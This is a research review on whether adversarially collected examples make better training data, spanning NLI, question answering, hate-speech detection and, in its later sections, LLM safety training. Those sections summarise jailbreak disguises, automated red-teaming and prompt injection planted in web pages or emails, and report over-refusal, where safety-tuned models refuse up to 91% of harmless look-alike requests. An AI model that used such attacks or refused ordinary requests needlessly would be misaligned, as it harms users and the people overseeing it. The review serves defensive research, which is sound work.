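Higher earnings probably don't explain the results of *Models in the Loop*. Base pay was the same in every condition, and the unassisted adversarial writers earned a bonus on only about one question in 50. The hope of a bonus could still have made them try harder, but they spent a median of 61.5 seconds on each question, only about four seconds more than writers who had no model to fool.

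Other researchers have changed the writing process without using a model as an opponent. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to four groups that wrote multiple-choice questions. One group wrote questions, and another also explained what made each question difficult. The other two groups received training and feedback over several rounds, either from experts or from fellow crowdworkers, and only the best writers continued to the next round.

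Asking for explanations did not make the questions harder. In a sample of 100 explanations, nearly half were copies or near-copies of others, such as a remark that the question required good knowledge. Expert feedback worked better. On questions where all the human checkers agreed, RoBERTa scored 13.9 points below people in the expert group and 7.0 points below them in the basic group. Expert-group questions were also harder to answer without seeing the question, so they contained fewer accidental clues. Part of the improvement must be due to selection, because only a fifth of the people who completed the training reached the final round.

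These harder questions were not clearly better for training. When Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one group's data and tested it on the others', no group's data had a substantial advantage. They cautioned that their sets, about 1,500 questions each, might be too small to show a difference.

Their results also suggest that repeated attempts alone do little to make questions harder. Everyone wrote two questions per passage, and the team had expected the second to be harder. In the expert group, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.7 points from the first to the second, and in the basic group it didn't change. Someone who makes ten attempts while watching a model's answers may behave differently.

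In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested instructions and small bonuses in NLI. They divided crowdworkers into three groups of similar ability, partly at random. After each weekly round, linguists looked for bad habits in the data and wrote new instructions for two of the groups. The instructions included a list of banned words for each label and optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shared no important words with the premise. Workers earned a bonus of 5 to 10 cents for each challenge they attempted. One of the two groups could also discuss the task with the linguists in a chatroom.

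After five rounds, a model trained on MultiNLI was right on 87% of the basic group's examples, 82% of those written under the linguists' instructions and 84% of those from the chatroom group. The labels in the last two sets were also harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. But training on them gave no clear advantage on MultiNLI or Adversarial NLI, and the chatroom had no measurable benefit. Parrish and colleagues noted that two earlier comparisons of NLI writing methods had not produced better training data either.

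So better instructions, expert advice and small payments can make examples harder without making them noticeably more useful for training. Immediate feedback from a model, or a bonus for fooling it, is therefore a more likely source of the benefit in *Models in the Loop*. If feedback steers writers away from easy ideas, as in the lighthouse example, that could also explain why the adversarial examples in the 20-round NLI experiment were more varied.

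The evidence for feedback is still indirect. The linguists paid people to follow particular instructions, not to fool a model, so their study provides little evidence about the effect of that incentive. Their tests may also have been poor at detecting improvements, since the adversarial data from the 20-round experiment did not improve MultiNLI scores either. None of these experiments showed people a model's answers without offering a bonus for fooling it, or offered the same bonus without showing the answers.

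## Can picking hard examples from ordinary data replace the adversarial process?

A team that only wants harder examples may not need people to interact with a model. It could collect ordinary examples, run a model on them afterwards and keep the ones the model got wrong. This standard-then-filtered dataset is the only one of the four kinds that Kaushik and colleagues did not build. If models trained on it did as well as models trained on adversarial data, the difficulty of the examples would probably explain most of the benefit, and a team could save the cost of having people write adversarial examples.

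### Removing the predictable examples

AFLite, the filter that Phang and colleagues applied to test sets, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a dataset of commonsense puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then tried it as a way to choose training data. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample of the data, such as 10%, and set that sample aside. Use the model to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
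2. Split these examples at random, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Score each example by the share of its predictions that were right.
4. Remove a batch of the highest-scoring examples, as long as their scores reach a set threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

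Filtering can keep an example that the classifiers get right half the time, so the filtered set is less extreme than a success-only set. The classifiers also never score examples they trained on.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000. They trained RoBERTa on the filtered set, on a random set of the same size and on all of SNLI. The table gives accuracy on some of their out-of-domain tests. In the "subsequence" part of HANS, the test built on shared words, the premise "The judge beside the singer laughed" might be paired with the hypothesis "The singer laughed".

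| Test | All of SNLI | Random third | AFLite third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, grammatical unit | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| NLI Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, noise | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

The filtered set did far better on HANS, but elsewhere it was usually within about two points of the full dataset, and on world knowledge the random set beat both. The HANS scores cover only hypotheses that don't follow from the premise, so a model could score higher just by choosing "entailment" less often.

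In image recognition, the amount of data mattered more than how it was chosen. A model trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 10.4% on a difficult outside test. The model scored 8.5% when trained on a random 40% and 20.6% when trained on the whole collection.

Filtering also left examples that people found harder. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI more strictly, human accuracy was 77.8% on the remaining examples, compared with 88.1% on the original data.

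### Found sentences and written ones

*DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) used both selection and adversarial writing for the same task, labelling sentences as positive, negative or neutral. For the first round, the team took sentences from eight million Yelp reviews. Half were sentences that their model had labelled positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. An angry review can contain a kind sentence, so five people labelled each sentence. The model had mislabelled 47% of them. The team kept the others too, which makes this round closer to Schapire's half-and-half mixture than to a set of only the sentences that fooled the model.

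In the second round, people tried to fool a new model trained on the first round's data, mostly by editing sentences from other reviews. They succeeded about 19% of the time, and the team again kept the attempts that failed. Five labels for a sentence cost about 12.5 cents in either round. The team also paid writers 30 cents per task, plus 30 cents for each success that passed the check.

Potts and colleagues preferred edited sentences to ones written from scratch because people without a sentence to edit kept reusing the same tricks. Many found they could fool the model by mentioning other people's praise and adding that it was mistaken. The edited sentences had a more varied vocabulary. Sentences picked from ordinary data avoid the problem of repeated tricks, since far more people wrote them and none were trying to fool a model.

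Adding the first round to the training data raised the model's average F1 on that round's test from 33.3% to 81.4%. (For labels, F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.) The starting score was low because the team had chosen test sentences on which the old model did no better than chance. On outside tests, the score rose from 72.2% to 72.7% for film reviews but fell from 79.7% to 73.1% for Yelp and from 76.6% to 72.5% for Amazon.

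The selected sentences may not have caused those losses. The team had also cut the Yelp and Amazon training data by more than 85%, and "neutral" had a different meaning in the older datasets, where it came from three-star reviews that often mixed praise with complaint. The team also had no set of randomly chosen Yelp sentences for comparison. The 2020 paper reports no model trained on the second round, so it doesn't show whether the found or the written sentences were better training data.

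### Hard, easy and ambiguous examples

An example can be difficult because it requires a rare skill or because its label is wrong. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these cases by recording the probability RoBERTa gave to each example's assigned label after each pass through the training data. They called the average of these probabilities confidence and their standard deviation variability.

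If a model gives an example's correct label probabilities of 20%, 80%, 40% and 90% over four training passes, confidence (the mean) is 57.5% and variability (the standard deviation) is about 29 points, so the example is "ambiguous". An example that stays near 95% is "easy to learn", and one that stays near 5% is "hard to learn". Most examples in the mapped datasets were easy to learn.

The researchers then trained new models on a third of each dataset. The table shows their accuracy on out-of-domain tests: a set of pronoun puzzles for models trained on WinoGrande, NLI Diagnostics for SNLI, and Adversarial SQuAD for QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

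| Training data | WinoGrande → pronoun puzzles | SNLI → NLI Diagnostics | QNLI → Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.0 | 61.8 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 85.6 | 60.4 | 78.3 |
| Hardest third | 87.2 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 87.6 | 63.5 | 83.9 |

Training on the ambiguous third gave better results than training on the whole dataset on all three tests, with little or no loss on ordinary tests. A model trained on an AFLite-filtered third of WinoGrande scored 86.6% on the pronoun puzzles, between the scores for the random and hard thirds. These results are good evidence that selection can help without any adversarial writing. But the model got the ambiguous examples right at some points in training and wrong at others, so a single check of its answers would have counted some of them as failures.

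RoBERTa performed at chance when trained on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, although it could still learn from random sets of similar size. Replacing a tenth of the 17% set with easy examples let the model learn the task. It then scored higher than the model trained on the random set on WinoGrande's own validation questions, but no higher on the pronoun puzzles.

The hard region contained many labelling mistakes. Swayamdipta and colleagues built a detector that flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 examples for low confidence. They relabelled 50 flagged examples and 50 unflagged ones without seeing the original labels. Of the flagged examples, 76% were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. So selecting hard examples collects wrong labels, just as keeping only the examples that fool the model does, even when no writer is paid a bonus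 for fooling it.

### When hard examples help

Whether a team should prefer hard or easy examples may depend on how many examples it has. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues worked this out mathematically for the perceptron in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). The perceptron is a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and chooses a label based on whether the total is positive or negative.

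In their theory, a "teacher" perceptron with weights *T* supplies the correct label *y* = sign(*T*·*x*) for each random input *x*. A briefly trained "probe" with weights *J* then measures how difficult the example is:

margin = *y* × (*J*·*x*)

A large positive margin means that the probe labels the example correctly and the example lies far from the boundary between the two labels. A margin near zero means that the example lies close to that boundary, and a negative margin means that the probe labels it incorrectly. The team keeps a fraction of the examples, chosen by margin, and trains a new perceptron on them.

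The new perceptron learns best from hard examples when it has many examples for each weight, because hard examples show exactly where the boundary lies. When it has few, easy examples work better, since they show roughly where the boundary lies and are less likely to mislead it. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained an image classifier on small and large sets of photographs. This pattern also fits the 20-round NLI experiment, where standard data led early on, although that team had not selected its adversarial examples for fooling the model.

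Picking hard examples can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. With random examples, the perceptron's error is inversely proportional to their number, so halving the error takes twice the data. If the probe ranks difficulty perfectly and the team becomes more selective as its pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples selected.

In this theory, an example can be hard even if the probe answers it correctly. If the probe's weights point in the same direction as the teacher's, every margin is positive, so the probe gets all the hard examples right. In adversarial collection, these examples would all count as failed attempts to fool the model.

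An imperfect probe limits how selective a team should be. If its weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, a team with plenty of data gains nothing by keeping less than 24% of it. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. For random inputs like these, the probe's error rate is the angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 5.6% and 11.1%. In both cases, a set made only of the probe's errors would therefore be less than a quarter the size of the smallest set worth keeping.

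Real data are messier than the data in the perceptron model, where the teacher labels every example correctly. On ImageNet, most of the difficulty measures that Sorscher and colleagues tested worked poorly, and the best let them discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Every measure also increased the imbalance between common and rare categories, so the team had to rebalance them. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selecting by a score is generally unsuitable when a team keeps 30% of its data or less. Pretraining may relax that limit, since Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model on a selected 10% of a smaller dataset and got results as good as with the full dataset.

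### Separating difficulty from noise

Neither a wrong answer nor a low probability tells a team whether an example is worth learning. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed comparing the model in training with a second model that has trained on separate, held-out data:

reducible loss = current model's loss − held-out model's loss

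The invented numbers below show how the rule works.

| Example | Current model's loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Difficult but learnable | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mislabelled | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The mislabelled example has the highest current loss, but the learnable one has the highest reducible loss, because the held-out model, trained on other data, can predict its label. At each step, Mindermann and colleagues drew a large random batch and trained on the 10% of examples with the highest reducible loss.

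They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 10% of the labels made wrong. Final accuracy was 28% when training on the highest-loss examples, 85% with random selection and 91% with selection by reducible loss. On clean sentiment data, reducible-loss selection reached 90% accuracy in three passes through the data and random selection took six, while high-loss selection never reached 90%. High-loss selection beat random selection on a clean set of grammar judgements, by 78% to 76%, so selecting for difficulty alone can sometimes help.

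Examples that the model has learned get low scores, but the rule can choose them again if the model later forgets them.

The rule could work poorly on adversarial data if the held-out examples were all ordinary. The second model would probably share the weaknesses that writers had exploited, so it would have a high loss on their genuine successes, and the rule might skip these as though they were mislabelled. Including verified adversarial examples in the held-out set should reduce this problem.

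### Do these results hold for newer language models?

Recent studies confirm that the best level of difficulty depends on the amount of data, but they weaken the general case for choosing hard examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured difficulty by the length of a problem's worked solution. They divided three collections of problems into easy, medium and hard thirds and fine-tuned the same small language model on each third. For one mathematics collection, the model trained on the medium third did best, scoring 68.3% on a standard test, compared with about 61% for the easy and hard thirds. The easy third was best for the other mathematics collection and for the science collection.

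Liu and colleagues found that the best difficulty rose with the number of examples. Removing the longest 10% of solutions helped with small sets, and removing the shortest 10% helped with large ones. Their explanation is that a model trained on easy problems learns them but can't extend the skill to harder ones, while a model trained on too few hard problems doesn't learn even those properly. The perceptron theory predicts the same direction of change, but in these experiments the best difficulty for any given amount of data was somewhere in the middle.

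Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five measures of difficulty, including versions of confidence and variability, on two language models with seven or eight billion parameters. On three sets of commonsense questions, random selection often matched or beat all five. The examples selected by difficulty came from a narrow part of each dataset, and the less representative a selection was, the lower the accuracy tended to be (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90).

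They then grouped similar examples into clusters and took one from each. On a varied collection of 50,000 instructions, training on the clustered 5% gave 62.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 61.8% for the most variable 5%, 61.2% for a random 5% and 62.2% for the whole collection. Those differences are small, but on a reasoning test, training on the most variable 1% gave only 7.5%, compared with 47.4% for a random 1%. The small ambiguous sets in *Dataset Cartography* failed in a similar way. Choosing the most difficult example in each cluster brought no further gain.

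These findings count against using confidence or variability as a general rule for language models. They don't disprove the earlier out-of-domain gains, because the commonsense experiments used validation questions from the same datasets as the training questions. Pandia and colleagues also note that they found a correlation and did not establish that poor coverage caused the low scores.

Hard examples can still be valuable in a narrow task. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compares equal-sized training sets for teaching a translation model to use specialist terms. Accuracy on those terms was 78.7% with only easy examples and 89.9% with only hard ones. A set with one quarter hard examples produced 71% of that gain, and a random sample came within 1.3 points of the all-hard set because the source text was already full of difficult sentences. Mixed sets can therefore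 keep most of the benefit of hard examples, which may also explain why they did so well on adversarial tests in the question-answering study.

Selecting examples that the model fails on has worked best in reinforcement learning. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) used GRPO, in which problems that the model always solves have no effect. The paper compared training on problems that a model solved less than a quarter of the time with training on an equal number of the others. The harder problems gave better results in five of six comparisons and the same result in the sixth. One small model scored 84% on school mathematics after training on the harder problems, 68% after training on the others, and 77% after training on all the problems.

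Much of this advantage depends on the method and the model. When Pikus and colleagues trained a weaker model, for which even the easy problems gave mixed results, training on the hardest tenth of problems beat training on a random tenth by only one point. Their out-of-domain test had only 15 questions, so the hard set's lead of 40.0% to 33.3% on it came from a single question. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) describes a more cautious score for reinforcement learning, which multiplies a model's room for improvement on a task by how much it improved in early training. Like reducible loss, this score is low for difficult tasks from which the model learns nothing.

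### Selection and writing have not had a fair contest

None of these studies compared training on selected ordinary examples with training on an equal number of adversarially written ones. DynaSent contains both kinds, but they differ in number and target different models. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and then on each round of Adversarial NLI. Starting from the filtered SNLI instead of the full set raised the scores from 58.5% to 65.1% on round one, from 48.3% to 49.1% on round two and from 50.1% to 52.8% on round three. Selection may add to the benefit of adversarial data, although this experiment did not test a random subset of SNLI of the same size.

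The two randomised question-answering studies give an indirect reason to doubt that picking hard examples from ordinary data could replace adversarial writing. In both, training on adversarial questions had different effects from training on ordinary ones, even when the adversarial questions were little or no harder for the model the writers were trying to fool, so the writers evidently contributed something besides difficulty.

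A filter can also find only the examples already in its pool. If one ordinary hypothesis in a thousand requires subtracting dates, a pool of 10,000 contains about ten of them. A writer who notices that the model can't subtract can write another such hypothesis straight away. Selection is more likely to work when the pool is as large as Yelp's eight million reviews and people can check the labels cheaply.

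## Does the finding hold for hate-speech detectors and safety training of language models?

People who post abuse look for wording that a hate-speech detector will miss, and some users of language models try to get harmful answers, whereas few users of a question-answering system want it to fail. An adversarial test is therefore closer to real use for detectors and language models, and the examples that fool them might be worth more as training data. But most posts and requests are harmless, and a detector that flags ordinary posts or a language model that refuses ordinary requests isn't much use.

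### The same trade-off in dialogue safety

Dinan and colleagues trained some BERT classifiers on standard offensive messages and others on an equal number of messages that had got past a classifier. After three rounds, the classifier trained on messages that had got past a classifier had an F1 score of 67.6 on adversarial messages, compared with 41.8 for the one trained on standard messages. It did worse on standard messages (83.7 against 88.0) and on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages (78.0 against 82.1). Kaushik and colleagues later found the same pattern in question answering.

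Extra pay can't explain the gap, because workers earned only points for beating the classifier. Selection could explain much of it. About 18% of the standard messages contained profanity, compared with less than 3% of the adversarial ones in every round, as one would expect if the classifier caught most messages with swear words.

The loss on standard messages was only about four points, perhaps because the team added nine harmless chat messages to the training data for every offensive one. The original classifier would probably have got most of these harmless messages right, so even the "success-only" classifier trained mainly on examples that the original could handle.

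### Hate-speech rounds with more successes were not more useful

In the hate-speech dataset from Vidgen and colleagues, which includes failed attempts, 36.6% of entries fooled the target model. The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets. After each round, the team trained a new model on the old and new entries.

In the first round, another annotator checked each entry. In later rounds, three to five annotators checked each original entry that had fooled the model, and one checked each entry made by editing another. Apparently, no one checked the original entries that failed to fool the model in those later rounds.

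The test sets contain both failed and successful attempts to fool the model, so unlike the Adversarial NLI tests, they don't favour training on successes. On the fourth round's test, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries) rose from 60.9 for the first model to 76.0 for the last. The gain was larger on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases covering 29 kinds of expression, such as threats and abuse quoted by people condemning it. The first model got 60% of these cases right and the last got 95%, compared with 77% for the best of four systems in an earlier evaluation.

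Some of that gain may have come from training on the kinds of weaknesses HateCheck tests. In the second round, the team gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests many of them. The project also had no group of annotators who wrote without a model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from adversarial writing and how much from adding about 33,000 training entries by well-trained annotators.

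The team also trained a model on each round alone. The table gives their macro F1 scores.

| Training data | Share that fooled the model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 54.7% | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 | 34.3% | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 | 27.8% | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 | 27.7% | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

Annotators fooled the model most often in round one, but its entries were by far the worst training data for the other rounds. The most likely reason is that round one has no entries made by editing others to reverse their labels, while these make up half of each later round. That difference has little to do with how often the model was fooled. Annotators also faced a different model in each round. Even so, ranking the rounds by fooling rate would have put the least useful one first.

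### A German dataset with two kinds of round

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) comes closer to comparing mixed and success-only data. Its German dataset, GAHD, has 10,996 entries collected in four rounds, each using a different method. In two rounds, people wrote or edited entries, and the team kept even those that failed to fool the model. In the other two, the team ran the model on existing text and picked out its apparent mistakes for annotators to check, so nearly every entry had fooled the model.

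To compare the rounds fairly, the team added 800 entries from each to the same ordinary training data. The last column shows how much accuracy on a German version of HateCheck changed from the starting 76.8%.

| Source of the 800 entries | Fooled the model | Hateful | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: people tried to fool a live model | 41% | 46% | +2.8 |
| Round 2: translated English adversarial entries | nearly all | 74% | +1.2 |
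| Round 3: newspaper sentences flagged as hateful | nearly all | 1.5% | −2.1 |
| Round 4: people edited entries to reverse the label | 31–38% | 39% | +1.3 |
| All rounds mixed | about 79% (estimate) | 42% | +9.8 |

Goldzycher and colleagues concluded from macro F1 that the entries people wrote by hand, in rounds one and four, were more useful than those from rounds two and three. But rounds one, two and four differ little in accuracy.

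The balance of labels probably matters more than the fooling rate. The newspaper sentences are nearly all harmless, because the team went looking for false alarms. Adding them raised accuracy on neutral statements about protected groups by 45 points but lowered it on direct threats by 27. Adding the translated entries, which are mostly hateful, lowered accuracy on the neutral statements by 31 points and raised it on implicit insults by 23. Since almost every label in round three contradicts the old model's answer, a new model can do well on that round just by flagging less often.

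The mixture of all four rounds did far better than any single round, and its 800 entries produced about four fifths of the gain from the full training set of 7,701. Judging from the published rates, about 79% of the mixture had fooled a model, so a training set can evidently consist mostly of successes and still work well if they come from different sources and include errors in both directions. Goldzycher and colleagues did not compare successes and failures from the same round, so we can't tell from GAHD what the failures contributed.

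### Attacks that succeed more often can teach less

Machine-written attacks allow a more direct check on whether success at fooling a model predicts usefulness as training data. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* trained T5, a language model, to imitate the first round of Adversarial NLI. One version only imitated the examples, and another used a small classifier to steer the text towards the intended label. The researchers compared both versions with existing attack programs, including one that replaces individual words. They added each program's output to a BERT model's training data and measured the model's accuracy on all three rounds.

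| Added examples | Correct labels | Fooled the original BERT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Word replacement | 51% | 96% | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Plain imitation | 39% | 76% | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Steered imitation | 78% | 78% | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

The fooling rates count only examples whose labels the researchers had confirmed. Word replacement fooled BERT most often, but it made BERT much less accurate on round one and somewhat less accurate on round two. Two other programs that altered existing examples without learning how people write them also lowered accuracy on those rounds. Label quality predicted which methods would help no better than the fooling rate did, since plain imitation produced the most wrong labels of the three and still helped.

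These programs differ in much more than their success rates, so the comparison doesn't show that training on a successful example helps less than training on a failed one from the same source. The best scores on rounds two and three, 43.4% and 40.2%, are also close to RoBERTa's scores on those rounds when it wasn't given the passages.

More surprisingly, the imitators' output was useful even though more than four fifths of the round-one examples they learned from were failed attempts.

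The method helped less with hate-speech detection. The team imitated the second round of the dataset from Vidgen and colleagues and measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random hateful entry a higher score than a random harmless one. Steered imitation raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on that round, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the next two rounds. Those two gains are about the size of the standard errors.

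A similar result holds for detectors that screen prompts before they reach a language model. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new malicious prompts over ten rounds. It started either from ordinary malicious prompts or from ones that a detector had missed, and in some versions another program reworded the results. The team retrained the detector, which was initially 82.1% accurate, and tested it on prompts set aside at the start.

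| Starting prompts | Original detector's accuracy on the new data | Accuracy after 5 rounds | Accuracy after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 81.1 | 92.8 |
| Three ordinary to two missed | 83.2 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| Missed only | 56.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Ordinary, reworded | 65.9 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Missed only, reworded | 32.9 | 93.2 | 94.2 |

The second column shows the fifth round. Starting from missed prompts brought quicker gains than starting from ordinary ones, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by the tenth round, and rewording the ordinary prompts worked just as well. Reworded missed prompts were much harder for the original detector than reworded ordinary prompts, yet the retrained detectors ended up within 0.1 points of each other. Chen and colleagues report only one score per version, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

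### When the target is a response

An entry in a hate-speech dataset has one correct label, whether or not it fools the detector. A red-team prompt, written to draw a harmful response from a language model, has no such label, so a team that trains on it needs either a good response for the model to imitate or a way to score the model's responses.

When an attempt to fool the model fails, the model's acceptable response can be used as a training target. But if the model nearly always responds that way, training on that response changes it very little. The model can learn more from a successful attempt, but the team must find a better response elsewhere to use as the target.

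Success is also less clear-cut, because a language model's output is usually partly random. The same prompt may produce a harmful response once in ten tries, so a team that tries each such prompt once will count some as successes and others as failures by luck. Trying each prompt many times and recording the share of harmful responses gives a better measure.

The largest difference is that failed attempts are less useful for balancing the training data in safety training. In question answering, they may have helped by making the training set more like ordinary questions. Failed attacks do this less well because refusal is usually the right response to them too. If every training prompt is harmful, a model can do perfectly by refusing everything, much as a model trained only on successful attempts can do well by reversing the old model's answers. To learn when not to refuse, a model needs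 harmless prompts, especially ones that look like attacks.

### Which attempts do safety teams train on?

Some teams keep only the attacks that succeed. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) disguised harmful requests in various ways and kept the cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. That left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. A successful attack doesn't show how the model should have responded, but here the model's own refusal of the plain request does.

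*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that uses separate classifiers to screen a language model's conversations. Part of the classifiers' training data came from automated attacks. When the researchers trained on every attack that their software had counted as successful, the classifiers began to flag harmless prompts, presumably because some of those attacks had drifted away from the original harmful request. The researchers then added a second filter, which compared the response to each attack with the response that a model without safety training gave to the original request. The attacks that remained, together with some harmless queries, generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

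Teams that use reinforcement learning often train on failures as well. In the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, one language model plays both attacker and defender. A judge scores each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request), and the defender's reward is (5 − score)/4. The model learns from every exchange, but attacks that earned the defender a low reward also go into a pool for further practice. The method chooses from the pool by this priority:

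priority = (1 − latest reward) + c × √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of attacks in the pool, n is how often the model has already practised on the given attack, and c sets how strongly the method favours attacks it has seldom replayed. An attack leaves the pool once the defender handles it well enough. The defender thus trains on all attempts and spends extra time on those that still succeed. With one seven-billion-parameter model, the success rates of six kinds of attack fell from between 39% and 95% before training to at most 3% afterwards. Wang and colleagues compared their method mainly with other defences that differ from it in many ways, so these results don't show how much the extra practice on successes added.

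*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest project of this kind, at OpenAI. The project deals mostly with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. An attacking model can try several versions of an attack on a defending model before it submits a final one. The team trains both models on the outcome of the final attack, whether or not it worked, and discards the earlier versions, including failed ones like the first two hypotheses in the lighthouse example.

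The defender earns its reward by both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. This removes much of the incentive to refuse everything, since a model that does nothing fails the task. Failed attacks may still have little effect on the defender if it trains with a method like GRPO, which gets no training signal from problems the model always solves.

Both this project and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that training against an attacker that keeps learning works better than training against one that doesn't. In the second study, the defender trained against an improving attacker was about 17% more robust than one trained against a static attacker. Like the 20-round NLI experiment, this supports updating the opponent, but it doesn't show which of the resulting attempts a team should keep.

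### The hardest half against a random half

None of these studies trained one language model on all attempts and another on an equal number of successes. The closest comparison is an experiment in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026). Two Llama models, with eight billion and three billion parameters, each responded 64 times to each of 5,000 adversarial prompts. Three other models judged the responses by majority vote.

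The researchers dropped the prompts that never drew a harmful response, about half of the total, and the few that always did. They then fine-tuned each model on either the hardest half of the remaining prompts or a random half, paired with the model's own safe responses. In the versions shown here, they also added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

| Model and training prompts | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused |
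|---|---|---|
| Larger model, before training | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Larger model, hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Larger model, random half | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Smaller model, before training | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Smaller model, hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Smaller model, random half | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on the hardest half of the prompts gave better protection, but the models also refused many more harmless requests. They did the same on a second set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The hardest half may therefore have made the models more likely to refuse requests in general, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Question answering shows a similar trade-off.

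Without the harmless prompts, the choice of half mattered much less. Attack success fell to about 3% or lower for both models with either half, but the models refused between 79% and 91% of the look-alikes. Adding harmless prompts reduced needless refusals far more than replacing some of the hardest attacks with easier ones did.

The "hardest" prompts were also only relatively hard, since a prompt could enter the larger model's hardest half by drawing a harmful response in only about one try in ten. The published distribution implies that if Gupta and colleagues had tried each prompt once, about 38% of the hardest half would have succeeded, compared with about 21% of the random half. So they compared two sets that both mixed successes and failures, one with nearly twice as many successes as the other. They left out the prompts that never worked, which are the clearest failures. Both models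 also belong to the same family.

In the *GPT-Red* project, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of a set of attacks succeeded over repeated trials, then trained OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on several kinds of task that they had left out of training. By the end of training, the model resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best case. Training on weaker attacks probably helped it resist stronger ones, although it was learning from many other tasks at the same time. However, attacks in the weaker half may still have worked in some trials, and the team did not report training a second copy on the stronger half, which might have taught the model more.

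## How should failed attempts be used in training?

Most teams should keep their failed attempts, check the apparent successes first, and train on both along with ordinary data. The evidence for keeping failures and mixing in ordinary data is fairly good, at least in question answering. There is much less evidence on how to weight the examples.

### What a failed attempt costs

Kaushik and colleagues paid 15 cents per question and another 15 cents for each one that fooled the model. Their BERT group wrote about 50,000 questions, and 13,590 (about 27%) fooled the model. At that rate, 1,000 questions cost $150 in base pay and about $40 in bonuses. Each training example therefore costs about 71 cents if a team keeps only the 270 successes, compared with about 19 cents if it keeps all 1,000 questions.

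If *b* is the base pay per question, *r* the bonus and *f* the fooling rate, then:

cost per example, successes only = b/f + r

cost per example, all attempts = b + r × f

The first cost is 1/*f* times the second, so the gap widens as models become harder to fool. The table uses the same pay with two lower fooling rates, the verified rate in Adversarial NLI and the rate for unassisted writers in *Models in the Loop*.

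| Fooling rate | Cost of 1,000 questions | Per example, successes only | Per example, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | $190.50 | $0.71 | $0.19 |
| 9.5% | $164.25 | $1.73 | $0.16 |
| 1.86% | $152.79 | $8.21 | $0.15 |

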